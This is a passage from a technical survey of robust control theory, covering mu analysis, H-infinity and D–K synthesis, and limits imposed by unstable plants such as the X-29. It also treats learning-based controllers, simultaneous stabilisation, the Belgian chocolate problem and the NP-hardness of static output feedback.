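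A set can also be too small. The inverting controller's stability guarantee covers only errors at the plant's inputs. When Skogestad and colleagues added an uncertainty of 35% in the time constants, the peak μ for robust stability rose from 0.53 to 4.77. They treated the time constants as complex numbers for convenience, which may exaggerate the figure, but the loop can also become unstable with real time constants. This happens, for example, if L changes by 20% too much and V by 20% too little, and the time constant is 10% longer than 75 minutes for the top composition and 10% shorter for the bottom one. The closed loop's fourth-degree polynomial then has a negative coefficient, so the loop is unstable. The μ-optimal controller is much less sensitive to the additional uncertainty, and its peak for robust stability rises from 0.72 to 0.99, which still passes.

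### H-infinity synthesis

So far μ has only served to judge given controllers. Methods for finding a good one build on H-infinity synthesis, which minimises the peak gain from disturbances to weighted errors for a single nominal plant. Doyle, Glover and colleagues (1989), in *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems*, gave the standard procedure:

1. Combine the plant and all weights into one system, with disturbances and control inputs going in, and weighted errors and measurements coming out.
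2. Choose a target γ for the peak gain and solve two Riccati equations that depend on γ. One resembles the equation for the LQR and the other the equation for the Kalman filter.
3. Check that both have suitable positive solutions and that the largest eigenvalue of their product is below γ². If so, a formula gives every controller that achieves a peak gain below γ. If not, no such controller exists.
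4. Lower γ after a success, raise it after a failure, and stop when the remaining interval is small enough.

A one-state plant shows how exact this test is. Let dx/dt = −x + u + w, where the controller measures x and should keep both x and u small whatever the disturbance w is. Only one equation remains,

(1/γ² − 1)X² − 2X + 1 = 0

and its smaller positive solution gives the controller u = −Xx. For γ = 0.8 the solution is X = 0.60. For γ = 0.7 the equation has no real solution, so no controller can achieve that gain. The limit is 0.707, where X = 1. As γ becomes very large, X approaches 0.41, which is the LQR gain and gives a peak gain of 0.77.

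The limit is easy to confirm. Under a constant disturbance of 1, the steady state satisfies x − u = 1, and the smallest vector (x, u) any controller can achieve is (0.5, −0.5), which has length 0.707.

H-infinity synthesis therefore finds the best possible peak gain to any accuracy, with a controller that has no more states than the plant and weights together. Doyle recalls that the first general solution, from 1984, needed several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced very complicated controllers. He also admits that the H-infinity criterion unrealistically assumes noise is always at the worst frequency, but says this assumption allowed noise and plant uncertainty to be measured in the same way: "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything."

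The guarantee covers only what the designer puts into the weights. NASA's lecture applies H-infinity synthesis to a flexible rocket and obtains respectable margins. The controller tolerates a gain range of 0.56 to 2.37 and has a phase margin of 35 degrees, but it inverts the rocket's first bending mode. With about 3% uncertainty in that mode's frequency, the analysis guarantees stability for only 76% of the uncertainty range, while a conventional controller shaped by hand tolerates almost 16 times the range. The H-infinity controller relies on a detail of the model that a cautious engineer would not have trusted, much as LQG does.

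### D–K iteration

Minimising μ would solve this problem, but there is no direct way to do it. *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) reviews an approach that replaces μ with an upper bound, which comes from changing the units of the signals. Skogestad and colleagues used a simplified form of this approach.

In the example M = [0 100; 0.01 0], measuring the second signal in units 100 times smaller turns M into [0 1; 1 0], whose size is 1. A diagonal Δ is unaffected by the change of units, so the loop is still the same, but the ordinary small-gain test now gives the exact answer. In general,

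μ(M) ≤ minimum over D of the size of DMD⁻¹

where D ranges over all scalings that leave every allowed Δ unchanged. Finding the best D is a convex problem, which computers solve reliably. For complex errors in at most three separate blocks, the bound equals μ. The column has exactly three, δ₁, δ₂ and Δ_P.

D–K iteration searches for a controller K and a scaling D that together make the peak of this bound small:

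1. Start with D equal to the identity matrix.
2. Hold D fixed and compute the best K for the rescaled plant by H-infinity synthesis.
3. Hold K fixed and compute the best D separately at each of many frequencies. If the peak is below 1, stop.
4. Fit a stable transfer function to these values of D, and return to step 2.

Schuster runs this procedure on the column. The first controller has six states and a peak μ of 1.18. The second has a peak μ of 1.02 but 22 states, because the fitted scalings add states of their own. A third round barely improves on this. NASA's lecture shows a larger improvement on a five-input manufacturing process, where an inverting controller is again too sensitive to actuator errors. Twelve rounds reduce the peak μ from 22 to 1.9. The final controller has 80 states, but a standard reduction method cuts it to five with similar performance.

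If the final peak is below 1, the controller meets the target for every plant in the set, regardless of how the search went, unless a narrow peak lies between the frequencies checked. But the search can stop at a controller that isn't the best, even among similar ones, because the problem is convex in K and in D separately but not in both together. NASA calls this the most serious limitation of the method. A final peak of 1.02 therefore doesn't prove that the specification is impossible.

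No known method avoids the alternation in general. *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* (2025) notes that no convex procedure is known for the general problem. *Iteratively Convex Frequency Data-Driven Synthesis of Structured MIMO Controllers* (2026) uses measured frequency responses instead of a fitted model, but still alternates between certifying a controller and improving it. *dkpy* (Adams, Dahdah and Forbes, 2025) provides an open-source Python implementation of ordinary D–K iteration.

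### Computing μ

Even judging a given controller is hard in principle. Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* that computing μ exactly is NP-hard when some or all of the errors are real numbers, as uncertain physical parameters are. This means that no known algorithm can compute it quickly in every case.

The proof starts from the problem of maximizing a quadratic function when each variable is confined to an interval, which was already known to be hard. Braatz and colleagues treat each variable as an uncertain parameter and the value of the function as the performance of a system. The maximum then reaches k exactly when μ reaches k, so a fast method for computing μ would also solve the quadratic problem.

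Toker and Özbay (1998), in *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation*, showed that computing μ is NP-hard even when all the errors are complex. With real errors, no fast algorithm can guarantee even an approximation within a fixed factor, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

These results concern the worst cases as the problem grows in size, and they have little bearing on a column with three blocks. In practice, engineers compute two bounds. The upper bound, from the scalings, proves that no error below a certain size can destabilise the loop. The lower bound comes from searching for a specific error that does destabilise it. If the two nearly agree, μ is known well enough. Otherwise, the designer knows only that the true margin is somewhere in between, and the safe choice is to rely on the upper bound and accept the extra conservatism.

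*Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) confirms that research still concentrates on such bounds. They usually work well. The French aerospace laboratory ONERA found that the best lower-bound algorithms are fast and very accurate on a collection of benchmark problems. Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, adds that the software returns the bad error it found, so an engineer can simulate the resulting plant and judge whether it is physically plausible.

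### From the column to the aircraft

Skogestad and colleagues expected that engineers would rarely install a μ-optimal controller as computed. They thought μ was mainly useful for analysing uncertain plants, and used the μ-optimal controller to estimate the best performance a simpler controller could achieve. Designs based on μ later became practical enough for demanding specifications, at least in simulation. In *Two-degree-of-freedom controller design*, Lundström, Skogestad and Doyle (1999) used μ to meet all the goals of a distillation benchmark set for a 1991 control conference.

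In *VSTOL first flight on an H∞ control law*, Hyde, Glover and Shanks (1995) report successful flight tests of a controller designed by H-infinity synthesis on a research Harrier, a jet that can take off and land vertically. In *An H∞ loop-shaping design for the VAAC Harrier*, Hyde writes that faster computers and numerically reliable solutions of the H-infinity problem made the project feasible.

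The method was H-infinity loop shaping, not D–K iteration. The designer first chooses weights that give the loop a suitable frequency response, and the synthesis then makes that loop robust. However, the Harrier's controller also changed with the flight condition. Hyde describes this gain scheduling, which the project first implemented by switching, in a later review of the work.

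## The X-29 aircraft and the most uncertainty one controller can cover

The distillation column is stable without control, so the control designer can always use less feedback, and with none the loop stays stable whatever the errors in the flows. An unstable plant needs feedback to stabilize it, and the controller relies on a model that is partly wrong. This limits how large an uncertainty set any single controller can cover.

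*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), a lecture given in 1989, explains such limits with the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity, so if the nose rises, the lift grows and pushes the nose up further. The designers wanted the aircraft to be slightly unstable at supersonic speed for efficiency, but this made it much more unstable at subsonic speed, where the unstable pole is as large as p = 6 radians per second. Without control, a disturbance then doubles about every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

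### The limit at an unstable pole

Take a plant P with one input, one output and multiplicative uncertainty of weight W. By the small-gain test, a controller K stabilises the whole set only if the peak of |WT| is below 1, where T = PK/(1 + PK). At the unstable pole s = p, P is infinite, so T(p) = 1. This holds for every K that stabilises the plant. (A K with a zero at p would only hide the diverging motion from the loop, and the motion would continue to grow.)

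The small-gain test concerns only the imaginary axis, and p lies to the right of it. But in a stable loop WT has no poles in the right half-plane, and by the maximum modulus theorem its size there cannot exceed its peak on the axis. Therefore

max over ω of |W(jω)T(jω)| ≥ |W(p)T(p)| = |W(p)|

If |W(p)| is 1 or more, no controller passes the test.

For example, let W(s) = 0.2 + s/w₀, which allows an error of 20% for slow motions and about 100% at the frequency w₀. Then W(p) is below 1 only if p < 0.8w₀. For the X-29's pole, this means w₀ has to be at least 7.5 radians per second, so the model has to remain useful up to at least that frequency.

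For the plant 1/(s − p), this condition is also sufficient. The constant gain K = p + 0.2w₀ makes WT equal to 0.2 + p/w₀ at every frequency, which is the lowest possible peak. Delays or unstable zeros in the plant make the limit stricter.

The limit has a physical cause. A model error Δ multiplies the input's effect on the diverging motion by 1 + W(p)Δ(p). Once |W(p)| reaches 1, this factor can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the set contains plants whose input barely affects the motion it should stop.

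With w₀ = 40, a plausible value for the X-29, W(6) is only 0.35, so one controller can stabilise the set with room to spare. But the aircraft also had to respond well to its pilot and keep a safety margin, which was much harder.

### Bode's integral

The sensitivity S = 1/(1 + PK) is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. Feedback reduces that effect at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and amplifies it where |S| is above 1. The reciprocal of the peak of |S| is the smallest distance from the Nyquist plot of PK to −1, which sets the guaranteed gain and phase margins.

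Suppose that the loop is stable and that the gain of PK eventually falls at least as fast as 1/ω². If PK has one unstable pole, at p, Bode's integral is

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = πp, taken over all ω from 0 to infinity

If there are several unstable poles, πp becomes π times the sum of their real parts, including those of any unstable poles in the controller. With no unstable poles, the integral is zero.

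The formula follows from S(p) = 0. Multiplying S by (s + p)/(s − p) removes this zero without changing |S| on the imaginary axis. The logarithm of the product then has no singularities in the right half-plane, so its integral around the half-plane is zero. At large s the logarithm is close to 2p/s, and integrating this term along a large semicircle gives the πp.

Lowering sensitivity at some frequencies therefore raises it at others, and an unstable plant adds a fixed amount to the total logarithm of sensitivity. Stein calls this logarithm "dirt" and compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

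A designer might hope to spread the dirt so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that it does no harm. Stein's answer is that a thin layer requires the loop to follow a precise curve around −1 over that whole range, and real hardware cannot do this. Above some frequency Ωₐ, which he calls the available bandwidth, the designer can only make sure that the loop gain falls off quickly. |S| is then close to 1, so nearly all the dirt has to fit below Ωₐ. The lowest peak comes from spreading it evenly there:

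peak of |S| ≥ exp(πp/Ωₐ), approximately

### Checking the X-29 figures

Stein puts the X-29's available bandwidth at about 40 radians per second. With p = 6 the lowest possible peak is exp(0.471), or 1.60. This assumes that feedback reduces no disturbance at any frequency. Stein also asks for low sensitivity at low frequencies, rising in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁ = 3 radians per second. The lowest peak then becomes

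exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ) = exp(21.85/40) = 1.73

which Stein gives as about 1.75.

Military specifications required a phase margin of 45 degrees. A peak of 1.31 or less guarantees this, but a peak of 1.73 guarantees only 34 degrees. Stein's best realisable loop reached 35 degrees. Several design teams had argued for years over why they could not meet the specification, and the aircraft eventually flew under a special exemption. By the formula, guaranteeing 45 degrees would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second. Stein recommends an available bandwidth of at least ten times the unstable pole.

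In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer repeated the analysis at NASA with detailed models of the X-29. The integral held to every decimal place he reported, but he found two weaknesses in the argument built on it.

A loop can have a high peak and still have a good phase margin. In one of Grauer's models, the peak is 1.8 and the phase margin is exactly 45 degrees, because the loop comes closest to −1 at a different frequency from the one where engineers measure phase margin. The formula therefore made a shortfall likely but did not prove it. In the most unstable flight condition he examined, where p is about 5.1, the margin was only 35 degrees. The peak there was 2.7 with the main digital controller and 2.0 with the analogue backup, both well above the theoretical minimum.

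The available bandwidth also depends partly on the controller. Stein attributed the figure of 40 to fuselage bending and the computers' sampling rate. Grauer found that the fuselage only began to bend at about 70 radians per second and that the computers were fast enough. An actuator with a pole at 20 limited the bandwidth instead, and the control law compensated for part of its lag. Using 20 in the formula would have predicted a peak of at least 2.6, which is too pessimistic for the backup controller. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design requirements. Bode's integral and the |W(p)| limit are exact, but the accuracy of exp(πp/Ωₐ) depends on the estimate of Ωₐ.

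### Which controllers the limits bind

Both exact results hold for every linear time-invariant controller K, whether it comes from H-infinity synthesis, trial and error or reinforcement learning. They also apply to small motions under a smooth neural-network policy with fixed weights, because such a policy is approximately linear near the equilibrium.

In 2019 Seiler listed the effect of these limits on reinforcement learning as an open question. Xu, Lee and colleagues tested it in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021), using a simulated cart that balances a one-metre rod. The controller measures only the position of one point on the rod. Lowering that point creates an unstable zero z and moves z closer to the unstable pole p. T must be 0 at z and 1 at p. In continuous time, these two constraints force the peak of |T|, and with it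 the peak amplification of sensor noise, to be at least (z + p)/|z − p|.

The table gives the corresponding limit for the sampled system, calculated from the study's parameters, and the share of trials in which the pole stayed up for ten seconds. The H-infinity controllers used a model fitted to data.

| Height of visible point | Minimum peak of T | Learned policy, exact position | H-infinity, exact position | Learned policy, colour camera | H-infinity, colour camera |
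|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100% | 76% | 58% | 35% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100% | 57% | 1% | 31% |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both kinds of controller get worse as the limit rises, and the decline starts earlier with the noisier camera. Noise amplification can't explain the failures at 0.7 metres with exact measurements, but a zero so close to the pole also causes large swings, and a trial ended as soon as the cart moved 0.6 metres from the centre.

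Nonlinear and time-varying controllers don't have a sensitivity function in the ordinary sense, so Bode's integral does not apply to them directly. They still face similar limits. Xu and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Khargonekar and Poolla that gives bounds for these controllers like the one on T.

A limit similar to the |W(p)| one also applies to every kind of controller. Suppose the diverging motion follows dx/dt = px + εu, starting from x = 1. As long as |u| stays below p/ε, the input is too weak to cancel the growth px. When |W(p)| is 1 or more, the set contains plants with arbitrarily small ε, so no controller can stop the motion in all of them with inputs below a common bound.

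Real actuators have such a bound. If |u| cannot exceed U, then even with ε = 1 no controller can bring the state back once it has passed U/p. In Stein's simulation of the X-29 with limits on how fast its control surfaces can move, a command slightly larger than one the loop could handle made the aircraft diverge. The Swedish Gripen fighter was about half as unstable as the X-29, yet a prototype crashed in 1989 because of oscillations involving saturated actuators. A redesigned version had a second accident in 1993 for similar reasons.

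### What a controller can escape by learning

For some uncertainty sets, no single linear controller can stabilise every plant, but a nonlinear controller can. An example is the pair of plants x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) and x(t+1) = a x(t) − b u(t), with a above 1, which differ only in the sign of the input's effect. Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier (2026), in *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization*, prove that no linear time-invariant controller stabilises both, however much memory it has.

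To see why, we can write the controller as a ratio N(z)/D(z) of polynomials, where D has leading coefficient 1. The two closed loops then have the characteristic polynomials (z − a)D(z) − bN(z) and (z − a)D(z) + bN(z). If a loop is stable, its polynomial is positive at every real z from 1 upwards. But at z = a the two polynomials equal −bN(a) and bN(a), which can't both be positive, so at least one loop is unstable.

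A controller that changes its own rule can handle this pair. It applies a test input, observes which way the state moves, and chooses the gain with the right sign. Adaptive control works this way. With noise, one test may not be enough, and the number needed can become very large.

*Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) studies a chain of n states in which the input drives only the last one. Each state passes on a fraction μ of its value to the one before it. The first state never decays by itself, so the controller has to act on it through the whole chain, and the sign of the final link is unknown. A test input is multiplied by μⁿ by the time it reaches the first state. With μ = 0.5 and test inputs as strong as the noise, the paper's bound implies that any method needs at least 240 samples to find a stabilising gain with 95% probability when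 n is 5, and about 250,000 when n is 10.

Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the data required to learn to control a system can grow exponentially with its controllability index, the number of steps the input takes to influence every state. The growth is no faster than exponential if every link in the chain from the input to the states has a minimum strength. Systems in which the input reaches all states quickly are therefore much easier to learn to control.

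Learning can be hard even when the plant is easy to identify. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers a similar chain whose first state grows by a factor r at each step. The only unknown is b, the input's direct effect on that state. If b is either 0 or some positive value, one static gain can stabilise both plants only if that value is below (2v/(r − 1))ⁿ, where v is the strength of the links and n is the number of states. For r = 3 and v = 0.5, this limit is 0.03 with five states and 0.001 with ten. The error in an estimate of b shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so the limit on the size of the uncertainty set also sets a minimum amount of data, which quadruples when the limit halves.

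The 2026 paper shows that a linear controller with enough memory can stabilise this second pair whatever the value of b, so the 2023 result is partly due to allowing only static gains. But the theorem does not specify how much memory is enough. In experiments with controllers that used the current state and two past ones, the largest b they could handle still shrank exponentially as states were added to the plant. For scalar plants that differ only in a, adding one past measurement to a static gain raises the limit from 2 to 4.

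Other plants need far less data than their size suggests. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2025) fits a model only to the unstable part of a plant and treats the stable part as uncertainty. The number of samples required then depends on the number of unstable modes and can stay the same as stable modes are added. In simulations with five unstable modes, this method needed less data than two methods that estimate the whole system, and its advantage grew with the number of stable modes.

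The method works only if some controller for the unstable part can tolerate an error as large as the stable part the model leaves out. If none can, more data about the unstable part doesn't help, because every controller fails for some stable part of that size. Zhang and colleagues suggest also learning some of the stable modes, which leaves a smaller error for the controller to cover.

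## The Belgian chocolate problem and finite lists of systems

Two plants that differ only in the sign of the input's effect defeat every linear time-invariant controller. A pair that differs in the sign of a is much easier. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), with a = 1.1 or a = −1.1

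A static gain k stabilises the first plant only if it lies between −2.1 and −0.1, and the second only if it lies between 0.1 and 2.1, so no static gain stabilises both. However, the rule u(t) = −0.21 x(t−1), which uses the previous state, works for both plants. With a = 1.1 the closed loop has the characteristic polynomial z² − 1.1z + 0.21, whose roots are 0.854 and 0.246, and with a = −1.1 the roots have the opposite signs. Either way, a disturbance eventually shrinks by about 15% per step. Any coefficient strictly between −1 and −0.1 would also work, and −0.3025 gives the fastest eventual decay because it puts both roots at 0.55 for the first plant and at −0.55 for the second.

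The rule works because the ratio of two successive measurements shows the sign of a. Once the faster-decaying term has died away, x(t−1) equals x(t)/0.854 for the first plant and −x(t)/0.854 for the second. The rule then acts like a gain of −0.246 on the first plant and +0.246 on the second, the right sign for each. Fujinami and colleagues use the example to motivate a gradient search over controllers with memory.

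### The same two values in a changing plant

Now let a alternate between 1.1 and −1.1 at every step. One step multiplies the pair (x(t), x(t−1)) by the matrix [a −0.21; 1 0], so two steps multiply it by

[−1.1 −0.21; 1 0] · [1.1 −0.21; 1 0] = [−1.42 0.231; 1.1 −0.21]

This matrix has eigenvalues of about −1.60 and −0.03, and the state grows by 60% every two steps. Without control it would grow by only 21%. The controller now makes the state grow faster because the sign it relies on is one step old and therefore always wrong.

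Because a regular alternation is predictable, a controller could cancel it by switching its own gain in time with the plant. If a can switch arbitrarily, no controller can stabilise the plant. Whatever input the controller chooses, the next value of a can be the one that gives a x(t) and u(t) the same sign, and then |x(t+1)| = 1.1 |x(t)| + |u(t)|. This also holds for nonlinear and learning controllers. The rest of the theory of simultaneous stabilisation assumes that the true plant stays the same.

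### Two plants and three plants

A single plant has a stabilising controller unless one of its unstable poles cancels against a zero. In *Solution to the Generalized Champagne Problem on Simultaneous Stabilization of Linear Systems*, Guan, Wang and colleagues review what happens as one controller has to stabilise more plants.

If one of two plants is 0, it returns nothing to the controller, so its loop is stable exactly when the controller is stable. A controller therefore stabilises both plants in the list {0, P} exactly when it is stable and stabilises P. Every other pair reduces to this case. A formula of Youla and Kučera generates all stabilising controllers for the first plant from a freely chosen stable system Q. Choosing Q so that the controller also stabilises the second plant amounts to stabilising an auxiliary plant with the stable system Q as its controller.

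Youla and colleagues found a simple test for when a stable controller exists. Between every two real unstable zeros, the plant must have an even number of real unstable poles. (Infinity counts as a zero if the plant's response vanishes there.) Engineers call this the parity interlacing property. The plant

P(s) = (s − 1)/((s − 2)(s + 1))

fails the test, because the single pole at 2 lies between the zeros at 1 and infinity. To see why this matters, write the controller as y(s)/x(s), with y of no higher degree than x. If the controller is stable, x has no root at any s ≥ 0, so it keeps one sign there, say positive. The closed-loop polynomial is

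Z(s) = (s − 2)(s + 1) x(s) + (s − 1) y(s)

At s = 1, Z equals −2x(1), which is negative. For large s the first term dominates and Z is positive, so Z has a root above 1 and the loop is unstable. If (s − 3) replaces the factor (s + 1), two poles lie between the zeros, Z(1) is positive, and a stable controller exists.

A third plant adds a condition on the controller's zeros. In the simplest case, this plant is an extremely large pure gain g. Then 1 + gK(s) = 0 can hold only where K(s) is almost zero, so the closed-loop poles lie next to the controller's zeros, which must therefore be stable too. A controller with stable zeros is called minimum-phase. In general, a single controller can stabilize all three plants exactly when an auxiliary plant can be stabilized by a controller that is both stable and minimum-phase.

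*Simultaneous stabilization of three or more plants* (Blondel, Gevers and colleagues, 1994) proved that conditions on the positive real axis alone, like those in the parity interlacing test, are not enough to guarantee that a single controller can stabilize three or more plants.

### What "rationally undecidable" means

A year earlier, Blondel and Gevers (1993) had proved an even stronger negative result in *Simultaneous Stabilizability of 3 Linear-systems Is Rationally Undecidable*. They considered conditions that combine the coefficients of the three plants through finitely many additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, check whether the results are positive, negative or zero, and join these checks with "and" and "or". No such condition is both necessary and sufficient for a common controller to exist.

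Blondel and Gevers proved something weaker than undecidability in the computer science sense, which means that no algorithm can answer the question. An exact condition is even known for some families of three plants, but it involves the elliptic modular function, which no finite sequence of arithmetic operations on the coefficients can reproduce.

The problem is hard because the controller's order, the number of its internal states, has no limit. For any fixed order, stability amounts to finitely many polynomial inequalities in the controller's coefficients. A method that Tarski published in the 1950s can eliminate those unknowns, but it usually takes too much computation to be practical. With no limit on the order, there are infinitely many such conditions, one for each order, and no finite condition replaces them all. Special structure can help, as in Qiu (2026), *Exact Decision and a Surjective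 Stabilizer Atlas for Affine Coprime-Factor Segments*, which gives an exact procedure for certain continuous families that join two plants, with no limit on the controller's order.

Guan and colleagues solved one three-plant problem completely. The plants are

- 0
- 2δ(s − 1)/(s + 1)
- 2δ(s − 1)²/(((1 + δ)s − (1 − δ))(s + 1))

and a common controller exists exactly when δ = 0 or |δ| > 1/16. Blondel and colleagues had posed the case δ = 1/17 as the "champagne problem", so the answer there is no, by a narrow margin.

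The proof substitutes z = (s − 1)/(s + 1), which maps the right half-plane to the unit disc. The plants become 0, 2δz and 2δz²/(z + δ). For a controller c, define f(z) = z + 2δz²c(z). Stabilising the first plant means that c, and hence f, has no poles in the disc. Stabilising the second means that f is zero only at z = 0, where its slope is 1. Stabilising the third means that f never takes the value −δ. But by a classical theorem, a function with the first two properties takes every value of size less than 1/16, which rules out any nonzero δ below 1/16. A δ of exactly 1/16 is also impossible, because a controller that worked there would still work for a slightly smaller δ.

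### The chocolate problem

In 1994 Blondel posed a similar question about a single plant with two poles and two zeros:

P(s) = (s² − 1)/(s² − 2δs + 1)

For δ between 0 and 1, the poles are δ ± j√(1 − δ²), on the unit circle in the right half-plane. As δ approaches 1, they close in on the unstable zero at s = 1, and at δ = 1 one of them cancels it. Blondel asked whether a stable, minimum-phase controller exists for δ = 0.9. In terms of polynomials, x and y must have all their roots in the left half-plane, y must have no higher degree than x, and

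Z(s) = (s² − 2δs + 1) x(s) + (s² − 1) y(s)

must have all its roots there as well. For δ = 0 the controller 0.5/(s + 1) works, since Z is then (s + 1)(s² + s/2 + 1/2). Parity interlacing is no obstacle for any δ below 1, because the plant has no real unstable poles.

The question stayed open for eight years. In 2002 Patel, Deodhare and Viswanath found an eleventh-order controller for δ = 0.9 by randomised search. It was far more complicated than necessary. According to Charles and Boston (2017), in *Exploiting algebraic structure in global optimization and the Belgian chocolate problem*, Burke and colleagues showed in 2005 that third order is enough. One such controller is

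K(s) = 1.91476/(s³ + 2.39280s² + 3.44759s + 1.91478)

which puts all five closed-loop poles near −0.12. But raising its gain by 0.002% makes the constant term of Z negative and the loop unstable. Other pole locations leave more room, but the example shows how little the existence of a common controller says about robustness. Guan and colleagues themselves remark that such problems have little engineering significance and are useful mainly for developing new methods.

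Later work sought the largest δ for which a controller exists. Charles and Boston noticed that in the best solutions found by computer, most roots of x, y and Z lay almost on the imaginary axis. They therefore placed those roots exactly on the axis, solved the resulting algebraic equations for δ, and then moved the roots slightly to the left. With a constant y and a third-degree x, setting Z = s⁵ gives a limit of 0.924 on δ, which controllers of that kind can approach but not reach.

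The upper bounds came from complex analysis. Bergweiler and Eremenko (2011), in *Goldberg's Constants*, lowered the bound to 0.999579 and found that a widely cited earlier bound was based on a computational error.

| Year | Largest possible δ | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2002 | above 0.7616 | analytical estimates |
| 2002 | above 0.937 | randomised search |
| 2007 | above 0.97397 | global optimisation |
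| 2007 | below 0.99999712 | estimates for analytic functions |
| 2011 | below 0.999579 | hyperbolic geometry |
| 2017 | above 0.98083 | roots on the imaginary axis |
| September 2026 | above 0.98463 | explicit polynomials |
| November 2026 | 0.98724 | exact solution |

### The exact threshold

The solution uses T = PK/(1 + PK). As in the limits for unstable plants, T must be 0 at the plant's unstable zero and 1 at its unstable poles. T is also 0 at the controller's zeros and 1 at its poles. If the controller has no zeros or poles in the right half-plane, T can equal 0 or 1 there only at the plant's unstable zero and its two unstable poles.

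After the right half-plane is mapped to the unit disc, T has to be 0 only at the centre and 1 only at the points ±jt, where

t = √((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))

For δ = 0.9, t is 0.229. As δ grows, the points move closer to the centre, so T must change from 0 to 1 over a shorter distance. Once δ is large enough, an analytic function that changes this fast near the centre will take one of the two values again elsewhere in the disc.

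In November 2026 Muhan Liu published a preprint that characterised the smallest possible t exactly and computed the corresponding δ as 0.987237. Ji, Wang and Yu (2026), in *The Exact Stabilizability Threshold for the Belgian Chocolate Problem*, proved the result by a different argument. The formula is

δ* = cos(πd/2)

where d is a probability. Imagine a particle that wanders at random from the origin until it hits the boundary of a certain region. The lower half of the boundary is the unit semicircle. The upper half is a curve whose distance from the origin at angle θ is exp(−√(θ(π − θ))). A slit also runs from −1 along the real axis towards the origin, just long enough that the particle is equally likely to hit the slit and the upper curve. Then d is the probability that it hits the semicircle, which is about 0.102. The smallest possible t is about 0.080.

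GPT 6.0 Astra, an OpenAI model, obtained the main result in October 2026, within a proof framework that Ji and colleagues had designed. Coding agents then helped write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Liu's Lean proof assumes some properties of the region and the optimal function, whereas the later proof derives everything from the definitions.

### Why the order grows without limit

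A controller exists for every δ below the threshold but not at the threshold itself. A controller that worked there would also work for a slightly larger δ, which is impossible.

Ji and colleagues show how to build the controllers below the threshold. They start from the function that solves the disc problem at the smallest t. This function is too irregular at the edge of the disc to come from any controller of finite order. But for a smaller δ, t is larger, so they can stretch the function outwards and use only its inner part, which is smooth up to the edge. They then cut off its Taylor series after enough terms to keep the required properties, and the resulting polynomials give the controller. Closer to the threshold, they can stretch the function less, so its irregular edge stays nearer the disc and the series needs more terms.

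No construction can avoid this growth in controller order. Suppose that, for some fixed n, controllers of order at most n worked for values of δ arbitrarily close to the threshold. Their functions T would be ratios of polynomials of bounded degree, and some sequence of them would converge to another such ratio. The limit would solve the disc problem at the smallest t. But that problem's only solutions are one function and its mirror image, and neither is a ratio of polynomials.

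Low-order controllers are enough for most of the range of δ. Ji and colleagues prove that controllers of orders one to four with a constant numerator can come arbitrarily close to δ = 0.707, 0.866, 0.924 and 0.951, respectively. At order six, controllers with a constant numerator can't get beyond 0.9574, but those with a sixth-degree numerator can reach at least 0.9629.

### Finding a controller with limited memory

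It is easy to check whether a given controller stabilises every plant in a list by computing the closed-loop roots for each plant. Finding a stabilising controller can be hard even for a single plant if the controller's structure is restricted. The standard example is static output feedback. The plant is dx/dt = Ax + Bu with measurements y = Cx, and the problem is to determine whether some constant matrix K in u = Ky makes A + BKC stable. Efficient methods exist if the full state is measured or the controller has as many states as the plant. No efficient method was known for a controller with partial measurements and no memory in 1995, when Blondel, Gevers and Lindquist called this problem "the most often mentioned specific open problem" in control theory.

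In September 2026 three groups proved that output feedback stabilization is NP-hard. *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The proof turns a 3SAT formula into a list of plants that need a common controller, then combines the list into one plant.

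Each variable becomes one entry of the gain matrix, where +1 stands for true and −1 for false. The gains can be any real numbers, so the plants have to force a clear choice. For each variable there is a four-state plant whose closed-loop polynomial is

s⁴ + s³ + (2λ + 3x)s² + (λ + x)s + λ² + 3λx + 1

where x is the gain and λ a large constant. As long as x isn't so negative that a coefficient changes sign, the Routh–Hurwitz test reduces to 2x² > 1. The gain must therefore be above 0.71 or below −0.71.

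Each clause also gets a four-state plant. For "A or B or not C" it is stable exactly when

L = 3 + 2(x_A + x_B − x_C)

is positive. If all three parts of the clause are false, L is below 3 − 6 × 0.707, or about −1.2. With gains of ±1, a single true part is enough to make L at least 1. So the plants have a common stabilising gain exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

In the second step, Ahmadi and colleagues combine all these plants into one large plant whose only measurement is the sum of their outputs. Each small plant then receives signals from the others, which could destabilize it. To prevent this, they give the plants widely separated natural frequencies by choosing values of λ that differ by at least 4,096 times the number of plants, and they prove that the interactions are then too weak to change the answer. A fast method for static output feedback would therefore also solve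 3SAT quickly. The numbers in the matrices stay moderate, so the hardness does not depend on enormous coefficients.

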